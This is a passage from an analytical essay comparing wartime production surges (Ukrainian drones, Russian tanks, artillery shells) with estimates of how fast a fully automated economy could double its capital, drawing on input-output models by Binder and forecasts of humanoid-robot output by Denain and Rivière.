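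China restricted exports of some drones and drone parts in 2023 and tightened its rules in 2024. Ukrainian output still nearly tripled in 2024 and almost doubled in 2025, so the restrictions did not cut off supply. They may have made parts more expensive or slowed deliveries, and output might have grown faster without them. Some Ukrainian companies responded by making their own motors and circuit boards, though these need imported magnets and chips. This raises the industry's closure, but it also requires buying machinery and training people. That brings drone makers closer to the slow growth that shell makers faced. China has not imposed a complete embargo, which would be a much harder test.

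Money limited output more visibly than parts did. In 2025 a deputy defence minister said that Ukraine could make 10 million drones a year, but Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year* reported that a lack of government contracts had held output to about 2 million in 2024. Manufacturers couldn't sell the surplus abroad either, because Ukraine had suspended arms exports. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) attributes the growth in 2025 largely to a record 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, in the state budget for domestically made drones. OSW estimates that a brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month but used only several hundred.

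Claims about capacity deserve some caution, since a workshop that could assemble more drones if someone bought the parts has capacity only in a loose sense. TechRadar reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky put capacity at 10 million drones a year in 2026 and spoke of plans for 20 million, with $1.1 billion of European funding to support the expansion. If the capacity figure of 10 million for 2025 was accurate, the industry used about 40 per cent of its capacity that year, and fuller use could more than double output again without any new workshops.

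### What one more doubling would take

To double its tank deliveries in a single year, Russia would have to go from 1,500, its 2024 level, to 3,000. About 200 of these would be new, so it would need to repair 230 a month, and the usable stock of June 2026 would last less than four months. The repair programme started quickly because Soviet industry had already done most of the work of building the tanks. It could not continue for long because the stock of those tanks was limited, and Russia's later deliveries will depend on how many new tanks it can build.

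For shells, the next doubling would be slow. Longer hours at existing plants could add some output, but most of the increase would have to come from production lines ordered two or three years earlier, with matching supplies of explosives and propellant. Rheinmetall, for example, planned to make up to 25,000 shells at its new plant in Unterlüß, Germany, in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027. Unlike a stock of old tanks, new plants keep producing year after year. If governments kept ordering shells, toolmakers and chemical companies could keep expanding the industry until it became large enough to strain its suppliers.

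Ukraine could probably double its drone output fastest, given enough money and continued access to Chinese parts. Several more doublings also look possible, because drones use only a small share of the world's electronics output. Ten doublings from the planned 7 million would mean about 7 billion drones a year, which would require every camera now made. That would take about 12 years at the recent pace, but Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short well before cameras do. Drone output could then grow only as fast as parts makers built new factories, which would need machine tools, metals and electricity.

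## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its capital

In each of these surges, the growing industry got machines, parts or stored goods from somewhere else. An economy that doubles all its capital can't do this. It must use its own output to replace whatever wears out and to build a second lathe, power station and mine for every one it already has. It also needs a second workforce, and the calculations below assume automation because factories can make robots and computers but not people.

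How fast an economy can double its capital depends on how much new capital it can make in a year compared with how much it already has.

### American manufacturing as one big factory

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the simplest version of this comparison for Forethought, using official figures for American manufacturing in 2022. Value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the materials and services they buy, was $2.6 trillion, and the factories' physical capital was worth $5.4 trillion. The note prints both figures in billions, but they must be trillions; the error doesn't affect the ratio. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data, gives value added of $2.68 trillion for that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's capital estimates, lists $2.81 trillion of capital in non-durable manufacturing alone.

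Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years, the naive doubling time of about two years in the Forethought note. But this is how long the factories would take to make a second set of plant if every new factory stood idle until the set was complete. If each one starts work as soon as it is ready, output rises along with capital. Capital then grows at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and

doubling time = ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 years

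A continuous rate of 0.48 a year means that capital grows by 62 per cent in twelve months, because the added capital also produces capital. All the growth rates below are continuous.

The 1.4-year doubling time ignores wear, because value added includes output that replaces old machines. If plant loses 8 per cent of its value a year, growth falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. Davidson and Hadshar also consider labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than workers, and they think running factories day and night would more than make up for the robots' cost. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. By this method they estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less, though their appendix ends with a more cautious "few years, rather than months or decades". The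 management factor is a judgement, and it affects the estimate more than the choice between simple division and compounding does.

A larger problem is that manufacturing doesn't reproduce itself. More than half of its capital makes non-durable goods such as food, chemicals and fuel. According to CEIC, the companies that make machinery own only $328 billion of capital, about 6 per cent of the manufacturing total. Factories also depend on mines, power stations, roads and builders, whose capital isn't in the $5.4 trillion. Mining and oil extraction alone have another $2 trillion. The single ratio therefore counts goods such as breakfast cereal as if they could be turned into steelworks, and leaves out the capital needed to supply the ore.

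### Charging a factory to one year

Forethought's second estimate starts with a humanoid robot. If it worked day and night, as well as a very productive person, it might produce $240,000 of value a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 figure depends on spreading the cost of the robot factory over many years.

Carl Shulman pointed out that a system doubling in a year must recover a factory's cost in about one year instead of ten. In the interview with Patel, he distinguished a machine's financial return from its physical return. A chip that does the work of someone paid $100 an hour can earn back its price within weeks, but a chip factory can't produce another chip factory in that time.

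Forethought expresses the extra cost of plant as a multiplier, the usual recovery period divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year recovery period, plant costs ten times as much per robot if the system doubles in one year and five times as much if it doubles in two. Let φ be the share of the robot's cost that pays for plant. The robot then earns back the full cost of its own reproduction in T years, where

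240,000 × T = 100,000 × [(1 − φ) + φ × 10/T]

T is 1.1 years if plant is a fifth of the robot's cost and 2.0 years if plant is the whole cost. This roughly matches the one to two years that Forethought reaches after its corrections, before it allows for cheaper labour.

The answer depends on φ, which can't be calculated from a robot maker's accounts alone. The price the maker pays for steel includes part of the cost of a steelworks, and the price the steelworks pays for electricity includes part of the cost of a power station. Input-output tables make it possible to trace these purchases all the way back through the supply chain.

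### All industries at once

The general calculation requires every industry to grow at the same rate, with no outside supplies and no consumption. Each good then has three uses. Industries use some of it up in production, some of it replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. For all goods together, this gives

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry, and g is the growth rate they share. I is the identity matrix, so Ix is simply total output. The other three are tables with a row for each good and a column for each industry that uses it:

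- A gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- D gives the amount of each good needed every year to replace the industry's worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.
- B gives the stock of each good that the industry must have installed as capital to produce a dollar of output a year.

The left side is the amount of each good that remains after current use and repairs, and the right side is the amount the industries need in order to expand at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which the two sides are equal for every good.

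An invented economy with two industries illustrates this. One industry makes materials, including energy, and the other makes machines, including buildings. Machines lose a tenth of their value each year.

| Per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (A) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Machines worn out each year (D) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Machines installed (B) | 1.50 | 0.50 |

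Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year. It needs $40 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it must produce $50 to have $40 left over. To do this it needs 1.5 × 50, or $75, of installed machines, while the machine industry needs 0.5 × 100, or $50. The economy's capital is therefore $125. Of the $100 of machines it makes in a year, $12.50 replace worn-out ones and $87.50 are additional. So

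g = 87.5 / 125 = 0.70 a year

and the economy doubles in just under 12 months. Shulman's point is built into this result. With no growth, each dollar of installed machines costs the economy 10 cents a year in replacements. At a growth rate of 0.70, it costs 80 cents, because the economy has to build the next machine so soon after the last. That is eight times as much, close to Shulman's tenfold increase.

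The result also depends on the proportions, here two dollars of machines for every dollar of materials. If a larger share of the plant made materials, some materials would pile up unused, and the machines that produced them would have been more useful elsewhere. With hundreds of industries, the equation is rewritten as x = g(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx, and a computer finds the best proportions. The largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B is 1/g. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one set of proportions corresponds to this eigenvalue, and that no other set can sustain faster growth.

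A second shift raises arms output once in a wartime surge, but in an economy that reproduces its capital, it raises the growth rate for as long as the shift continues. If the machines in the example ran for twice as many hours, $62.50 worth of them could produce the same output. Growth would rise to 1.5 a year if machines wear out with age, or to 1.4 if they wear out with use.

### Binder's results for the American economy

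*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this equation for 398 American industries, using the input-output tables for 2017. The entries in A come from what each industry bought. For B and D, Binder combined official estimates of each industry's capital with data on about 60 types of equipment and structures, and matched each type to the industry that makes it. Private capital came to about $27 trillion. Binder also included the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry relies on, which raised the total to about $34 trillion and lowered the growth rate.

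The table gives the maximum annual growth rate as Binder adds each cost in turn. The doubling times are for plants that are staffed around the clock but still stop for maintenance and cooling.

| Costs included | Present hours | Staffed around the clock | All 168 hours a week | Doubling time, staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
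| Dearer ore and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Delays before new capital starts work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

With free labour and present hours, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. These figures assume that capital wears out with age. If it wore out in proportion to use, the free-labour rate would be about 0.025 lower with plants staffed around the clock and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week.

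Replacing workers has a surprisingly small effect. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it hardly stops. A $425,000 server installation, including its share of the building and power supply, replaces about 130 people. At $70,000 a worker, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents of robots and 5 cents of data centre. With plants staffed around the clock, multiplying both costs by ten lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which still means a doubling in 18 months. A tenfold increase is a fairly demanding test for robots but a weaker one for computers, because Binder's figure for the computing power that matches a human brain comes from an estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The increase probably doesn't reach the upper end of that range.

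The economy in these calculations produces a very different mix of goods from today's American economy. Construction accounts for 19.5 per cent of its output, compared with 4.7 per cent in America now, and machinery for 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent. Robots and data centres together make up about 2 per cent. Self-reproduction consists mostly of building, machining and metalmaking, so the growth rate would hardly change if robots turned out somewhat more expensive than expected.

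Binder also ran the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using a coarser division into 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are faulty, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 in these data, compared with 0.61 when using 398 industries, so the coarser division lowers the result by about a tenth. The doubling times range from 1.0 to 1.8 years, and the American result is evidently not unique to that country.

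### Waiting for new plant

A new factory adds nothing to output until it opens, and in the meantime the rest of the economy has grown. Suppose that a unit of working capital makes a units of new capital a year, and that each new unit waits L years before it starts work. The capital that enters service today was produced L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Ignoring wear, the growth rate is therefore

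g = a × e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, we find it by trial and error. If a is 0.8 and the wait is one year, g is about 0.49, since e^(−0.49) is 0.613 and 0.8 × 0.613 is 0.49. The doubling time is then 17 months, compared with 10 months with no wait. The same formula, with a equal to 1, gave the effect of start-up delays on a self-reproducing aircraft industry.

| Wait before new capital works | Doubling time if a = 0.8 | Doubling time if a = 1.6 |
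|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 6 months | 14.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 year | 17.0 months | 11.0 months |
| 2 years | 22.1 months | 15.4 months |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time when there is no wait, but cuts it by only 30 per cent when the wait is two years. The same wait slows growth more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster.

For the main result, Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders use materials throughout a project and the last ones arrive shortly before it opens, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive.

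The wartime record suggests that these waits are too short, because a factory takes time to reach full output after its building is finished. Chrysler's tank plant took 28 months to reach its record output, and Willow Run took about 40. Robots might avoid some of this delay, particularly the training of new workers, but factories would still need drawings and tooling, and early faults would still need fixing. With waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 before any allowance for depletion. Delays on a wartime scale would therefore lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, which is still far shorter than the decades that capital takes to double today.

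### Ore, fuel and consumption

As an economy doubles, it has to mine poorer ore. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining capital per ton, and iron about one and a half times. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil is a greater constraint. Building four times today's capital with present methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. If oil, gas and all other mining needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate with plants staffed around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.32, mostly because of oil and gas. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

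Binder's main result, the 0.70 in the table above, allows for this by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction. A separate calculation for a fully electric economy gives lower rates, 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, even at the costs expected for 2030. Neither rate includes delays. If structures and equipment each make up half of new capital, as they nearly do in Binder's model, the delays that reduce 0.70 to 0.59 would reduce these rates to about 0.44 and 0.40, and the economy would double in 19 to 21 months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder likewise puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. The solar figure may still be optimistic, since it assumes that factories run through the night with four hours of battery storage.

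So far, all output beyond replacement has gone into new capital. If people consume some of it, growth slows in proportion. To estimate by how much, Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which the best growth rate is

g = (g_max − ρ) / θ

where g_max is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how much they dislike consuming far less now than later. Values of 0.10 for ρ and 1.5 for θ reproduce Binder's figures to within rounding. With a maximum of 0.59, growth comes to about 0.32 and the economy doubles in 2.2 years, while reinvesting a little over half of its net output. Binder's later essay gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half. That implies a maximum doubling time of 10 months, which is about what the tables give before depletion and delays.

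Whether people would reinvest that much depends more on politics and competition than on industry. Binder compares two equal countries whose capital could grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. Today, Binder notes, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital. Actual growth is so far below the calculated rates mainly because more factories would be of little use without workers to run them.

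### The rate for 1947

Binder considers the production methods of 2017 a poor fit for a robot economy, because engineers chose them when workers were expensive. In a later part of the series, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with older American tables. The rate for 1947 was more than twice the rate for 2017. Between those years, companies replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also tends to raise the capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment may lose money when wages are high, but when labour is nearly free it is a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery.

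Taken at face value, the 1947 result means that the American economy soon after the war could have doubled its capital in less than seven months if it had had unlimited free labour and used its whole net output to build more capital. During the war, business capital grew at a rate that would have doubled it in about 19 years. Some statistics of the period omit government-owned plants, and leaving them out of the 1947 capital stock would make the calculated rate too high. But these plants made up 22 per cent of business capital in 1945 and 7 per cent in 1950, too little to explain a twofold difference.

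Binder then asked how fast the economy could grow if it adapted its methods to cheap labour without inventing anything new. The starting point was 0.68 a year, from a version with separate delays for each industry. Removing the offices, personnel departments and other things that companies need only because they employ people raised the rate to 0.88. Binder has the most confidence in this step. Adding better management, cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and greater use of labour in place of machines raised the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. Another calculation used the best method for each of 97 comparable products from five tables between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, it gave as much as 1.84.

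Forethought's podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, covers the case for short-lived equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years. A machine built to last 30 years would do nearly all its work after becoming a negligible part of that economy, so its builders would do better to make two cheap, short-lived machines now.

Binder estimates a maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This still assumes that the economy reinvests everything, and Binder did not recalculate the cost of depletion for the new mix of methods. With consumption at the level assumed earlier, the doubling time becomes about 7 to 14 months. The slower end seems better supported because it requires little more than removing the offices and choosing older methods for goods comparable in physical units, such as tons of metal.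 The faster end also uses older methods for goods comparable only by their inflation-adjusted value, and it relies on rough estimates of how much AI could improve management and how much builders could save by making equipment less durable.

The 1947 result also complicates the idea that growth would speed up as robot makers gained experience. American industry gained seven decades of experience after 1947, yet its maximum growth rate fell by more than half. Based on learning curves from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. But those curves measure falling costs, which came partly from saving labour. In an automated economy, only savings in capital, materials or time would speed up growth.

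### How well the assumptions hold

Full automation is the assumption that matters most, but Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would delay growth less than one might think. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and engineers might have automated the remaining tasks by then.

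The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every worker can and will do the remaining task. If half stay in jobs such as teaching and nursing, production can grow only tenfold. If the task takes years of training, the limit comes even sooner. Wartime factories retrained many people quickly, but mostly by breaking skilled jobs into simple steps, which may be the steps robots would take over first.

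Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* raises a related objection to economic models in general. Basic models predict accelerating growth once AI does all the work, because a larger economy also produces more ideas. But something other than the supply of workers may also be limiting growth today, and the models would miss it. Binder's calculation avoids part of this objection because it doesn't need new ideas. It still leaves out any bottleneck that appears neither as a purchase nor as a piece of capital, such as permits, land disputes or the time needed to find and fix faults.

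In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that links to the podcast, Grilo (2026) thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because a maximum growth rate is how fast capital could multiply if the robots existed and their owners wanted as much capital as possible, and the tables establish neither condition.

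Assuming fixed methods is safer because it mostly makes the estimate too low. The tables describe processes that already work, and an automated economy could keep any it couldn't improve. The exceptions are methods that can't continue on a larger scale, above all burning oil. At the other extreme, engineers can ignore the tables and design new systems for a world of cheap robot labour. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* found only one public example of such work with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. The results of such designs depend on engineering details that can't be checked against economic statistics.

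The tables are in dollars, and automation would change prices drastically, but a change in price alone doesn't affect the growth rate. If machines in the two-industry example fell to half their price, several entries in the table would change, but the growth rate would still be 0.70 because the same plant would produce the same machines. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. The tables also have a respectable record of predicting physical quantities. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

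Dollar figures mislead when they don't correspond to goods. Ireland's calculated rate is 1.14 a year, the highest of the countries compared, because multinational companies report profits there that their Irish factories didn't earn. Industry averages can also mislead, because a single industry may make both simple and very elaborate products.

Used machines cause a less obvious error. Official statistics count capital at its value after depreciation. If a ten-year-old press has lost half its value but still stamps as many parts as before, the statistics understate how much new machinery the same output would need. This matters because nearly all machinery is new in an economy that doubles every year. Suppose the $125 of machines in the example would cost $180 to buy new. Growth would then be about 100/180, or 0.56, even though hardly any machines would be old enough to need replacing. In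 the other direction, official depreciation includes obsolescence, which would stop if technology stood still, so Binder's allowance for wear is probably too high.

Closure is the share of its own needs that a system can supply. Binder's model assumes complete closure by setting foreign trade to zero, so it in effect treats imported parts as if the American industry of the same name had made them. This causes little error for steel or cement. It is more doubtful for the most advanced computer chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Making these chips may take much more capital than the average American chip plant needs.

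In steady growth, even a large error like this would have a limited effect, because data centres make up only half a per cent of output. But a country may be unable to make some machines at any price. Without access to ASML's machines or an equivalent, an American robot economy could expand its most advanced chip production only until it had used up the capacity it had already imported. Binder's rates therefore describe the industrial world as a whole better than any single country, and a country cut off from trade would first have to build the industries it lacked.

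## The move from today's factories to a self-reproducing economy

A maximum growth rate applies to an economy whose industries are already in the right proportions, and today's industries are far from those proportions. The economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. Existing industry could build the first automated factories, much as the industry of the 1940s built American aircraft plants, and some existing plants could convert. Conversion, supply from existing industry and self-reproduction would therefore happen together. Binder has modelled this transition in two ways, and Denain and Rivière have forecast robot output from the factories and parts required.

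### An automated sector with outside investment

Binder's simpler model starts with an automated sector that has no capital. Each year it receives a fraction f of national output Y from the rest of the economy. It also reinvests everything it makes, which alone would make its capital K grow at rate g. Its capital therefore changes at the rate

dK/dt = gK + fY

If the old economy stays the same size, the solution is

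K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. Let v be the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. The new sector then needs capital of vY. Setting K equal to vY gives the time to double total output:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/f)

About 13 per cent of American GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. Binder takes this as a rough upper limit for f, because the automated sector does not need most consumer goods and services. Total output doubles in about five years if f is 13 per cent, and still doubles in about twelve if f is 0.1 per cent. A growth rate of 0.6 a year and a capital-output ratio of 3 give similar doubling times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

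The investment fraction matters so little because the sector can make up for a smaller start by growing for longer. Halving f delays the result by roughly one doubling time of the automated sector, which is 14 months at a growth rate of 0.6. Going from 13 per cent to 0.1 per cent halves f about seven times, which adds eight years. The growth rate matters much more. If g were 0.3, total output would take 7 years to double at the higher investment fraction and 23 years at the lower one.

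With f at 13 per cent, outside investment supplies only about a fifth of the sector's capital by the time total output doubles, and the sector makes the rest itself. Whatever the value of f, the sector's own production of capital overtakes the outside supply after 14 months. But the outside supply makes early growth faster than the sector could sustain alone. On the same numbers, the sector's capital grows 2.8-fold in the second year and 2.2-fold in the third, and growth then approaches a steady 1.8-fold a year.

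The five-year figure is probably too optimistic. Much of today's investment replaces worn-out capital, so an economy that diverted all of it would start to shrink, but the model assumes that the economy stays the same size. It also assumes that a dollar diverted from housebuilding could buy a dollar's worth of machine tools.

### The transition industry by industry

Binder's second model drops that last assumption by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. New capital must come from the output left after industries have used their inputs, replaced worn-out plant and supplied households with as much as they consume today. A computer finds the plan that leads to the largest economy with its industries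 in the proportions that allow the fastest growth.

The planner's final goal has little effect on what the economy should build early on. The turnpike theorem implies that even a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoes only near the end.

Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start so small. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that primary metals would rise from 0.6 per cent of American output now to 6.7 per cent in the fastest-growing economy, and machinery's share would rise even more. The rest of the economy can expand a small industry quickly, as it did with synthetic rubber. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each unit of output. The table shows how many years their output takes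 to grow, assuming no construction delays.

| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computers at cost, staffed around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With plants staffed around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its best proportions and doubles about as fast as the maximum growth rate allows. Binder considers energy the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs it. This seems sensible, because someone who looked only at machinery would conclude that the economy had doubled within months.

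Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Some of this gain comes from using existing plants more fully, which can happen only once. The model also assumes a mature automated economy from the start, so it leaves out the time needed to make or hire the workforce for the extra shifts.

In Binder's description of the early years, investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise at first. Idle factories restart, and more people may work in factories than before. Machine tools are scarce, as they were in 1941.

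### Saving and construction time

In the 71-industry model, output grows while consumption stays fixed, so the share of output reinvested passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth, well above the share that even the Soviet Union devoted to defence in 1942. Binder acknowledges that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long, and so also ran the model with limits on reinvestment and delays before new capital starts work. The table shows how many years utilities take to double when plants are staffed around the clock.

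| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than about 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent makes almost no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings. Delays matter more, with a one-year delay adding about three years to the first doubling. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

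Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, since robots could build around the clock. Wartime experience makes this look short. The doubling time rises roughly linearly with the delay, so an average of 18 months would imply a first doubling of about seven years. However, the model starts with no construction under way, whereas a real economy would already have power stations and factories close to completion. It may also have shifted toward data centres, robots and other capital goods before automation was complete. Binder mentions this last possibility but leaves it out of the calculation.

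### How much would reusing old capital help?

The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, commercial buildings and healthcare. A fast-growing economy would need less of these, so Binder let the planner demolish existing capital and use its components for new plant. Recovering a car factory's building, for example, saves constructing an equivalent one elsewhere. Even if every component kept its full value, which Binder considers unrealistic, utilities would double at most a few months sooner.

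Reusing existing capital to save a few months is a small gain. An economy growing at 0.7 a year expands by 19 per cent in three months, so saving three months has about the same effect as increasing the initial stock of useful capital by a fifth. According to Binder, reuse saves so little because most existing capital makes things that people still need, and most of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

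Binder also let households postpone purchases of durable goods, but this had a negligible effect because durable goods make up less than 2 per cent of consumption in the model. That share looks low, since they account for about a tenth of American consumer spending in the national accounts, though much of that money goes to importers and retailers. A higher share would make postponement more useful, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

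The small gain seems hard to reconcile with the war, when conversion supplied about 45 per cent of the increase in American war output after 1941. The difference is partly that Binder measures electricity, while the wartime figures measure arms. Car plants can be converted to make gun parts but not to generate electricity. Conversion helped the United States multiply its output of tanks and aircraft engines, while its electricity and steel output grew far more slowly.

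The model also includes much conversion before the planner demolishes anything. Most of the wartime cuts in American civilian output came from investment, and Binder's planner can make the same cuts from the first day by moving builders and steel from extra homes and shops to power stations and factories. The few months saved are only the additional gain from taking existing buildings and machines out of their present use.

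Switching products within an industry is free and immediate in the model. A maker of farm machinery, for instance, can start making machine tools without new fixtures or retraining. Wartime car plants took months to make such changes, and the shell plant in Mesquite shows that even a switch between similar products can fail. Binder's first doubling may therefore be somewhat too fast, even though reusing old capital adds little to it.

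Converting car plants to make robots would help with only a small part of the transition. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent of output, compared with 1.8 per cent for motor vehicles today. The car industry could therefore supply much of the plant for the first robots. But vehicle production would have to grow to 6.2 per cent of output, because the expanding industries need trucks and other vehicles. Even with a large supply of robots, the economy would be short of power stations, metals and machinery.

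### Factories for ten million robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They forecast how many the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work. Their forecast covers conversion and outside supply but not self-reproduction.

They think a robot factory with ample money would take 6 to 9 months to build in China, where 10 to 12 months is normal. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries it takes two years or more to build a comparable factory, so converting a car plant is more attractive there. A full retooling of an American assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months. Their example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Switching from cars to robots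 would probably be harder, since Ford's plant was still making vehicles after its switch.

Building ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The American aircraft industry had more floor space than that in 1943. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, numbers that would not strain a large economy.

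To estimate floor space, Denain and Rivière assume that plants like Agility Robotics' will achieve 60 per cent of its target output, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year. That plant has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but currently makes 150 to 500. At its present output, ten million robots would need at least twelve times as much space as they estimate. Their assumption is still reasonable, because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year.

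The same figures cast doubt on Todd's estimate, based on comparing cars and robots by weight, that converted car plants could make almost a billion robots a year. At 0.1 cars per square foot, the plants that make the world's 90 million cars a year have about 900 million square feet of floor space. If robots need as much space as Denain and Rivière assume, converting all of it would yield only about 80 million robots a year. A robot weighs far less than a car but has many joints to assemble and test. In discussing the estimate, Todd accepted that robots might need twice as much processing as the weight comparison implied, but the floor-space figures suggest a difference closer to tenfold. Designs may become easier to assemble, so 80 million isn't a firm limit.

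### The gearbox limit

Parts are a tighter constraint than buildings. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
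| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Reducers are precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid has six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of these reducers a year, which gives the limit of 500,000 robots. Ten million robots would need 60 million, 20 times present output, and other customers would still want some of them.

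Reducer makers need tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip factory. Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold rise in output by 2030 a reasonable minimum and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies copy this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for only about 1.7 million to 5 million robots a year. Warehouses may manage with simpler grippers, and good software can partly make up for less dexterous hands.

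Taking factories and parts together, they consider 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 million to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. They get a higher range, 10 million to 30 million, by applying the acceleration seen in wartime surges to robot production, but that method doesn't account for the supply of gearboxes or for the wait for new factories, which wouldn't open until well into 2028.

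The forecast fits reasonably well with Binder's 71-industry model, in which the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. If annual robot output reached 5 million to 10 million three years after the surge in demand and doubled in the fourth year, roughly 12 million to 22 million robots would exist by then. But Binder's model starts with a fully automated economy, so the two may agree partly by chance.

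### The case for a faster start

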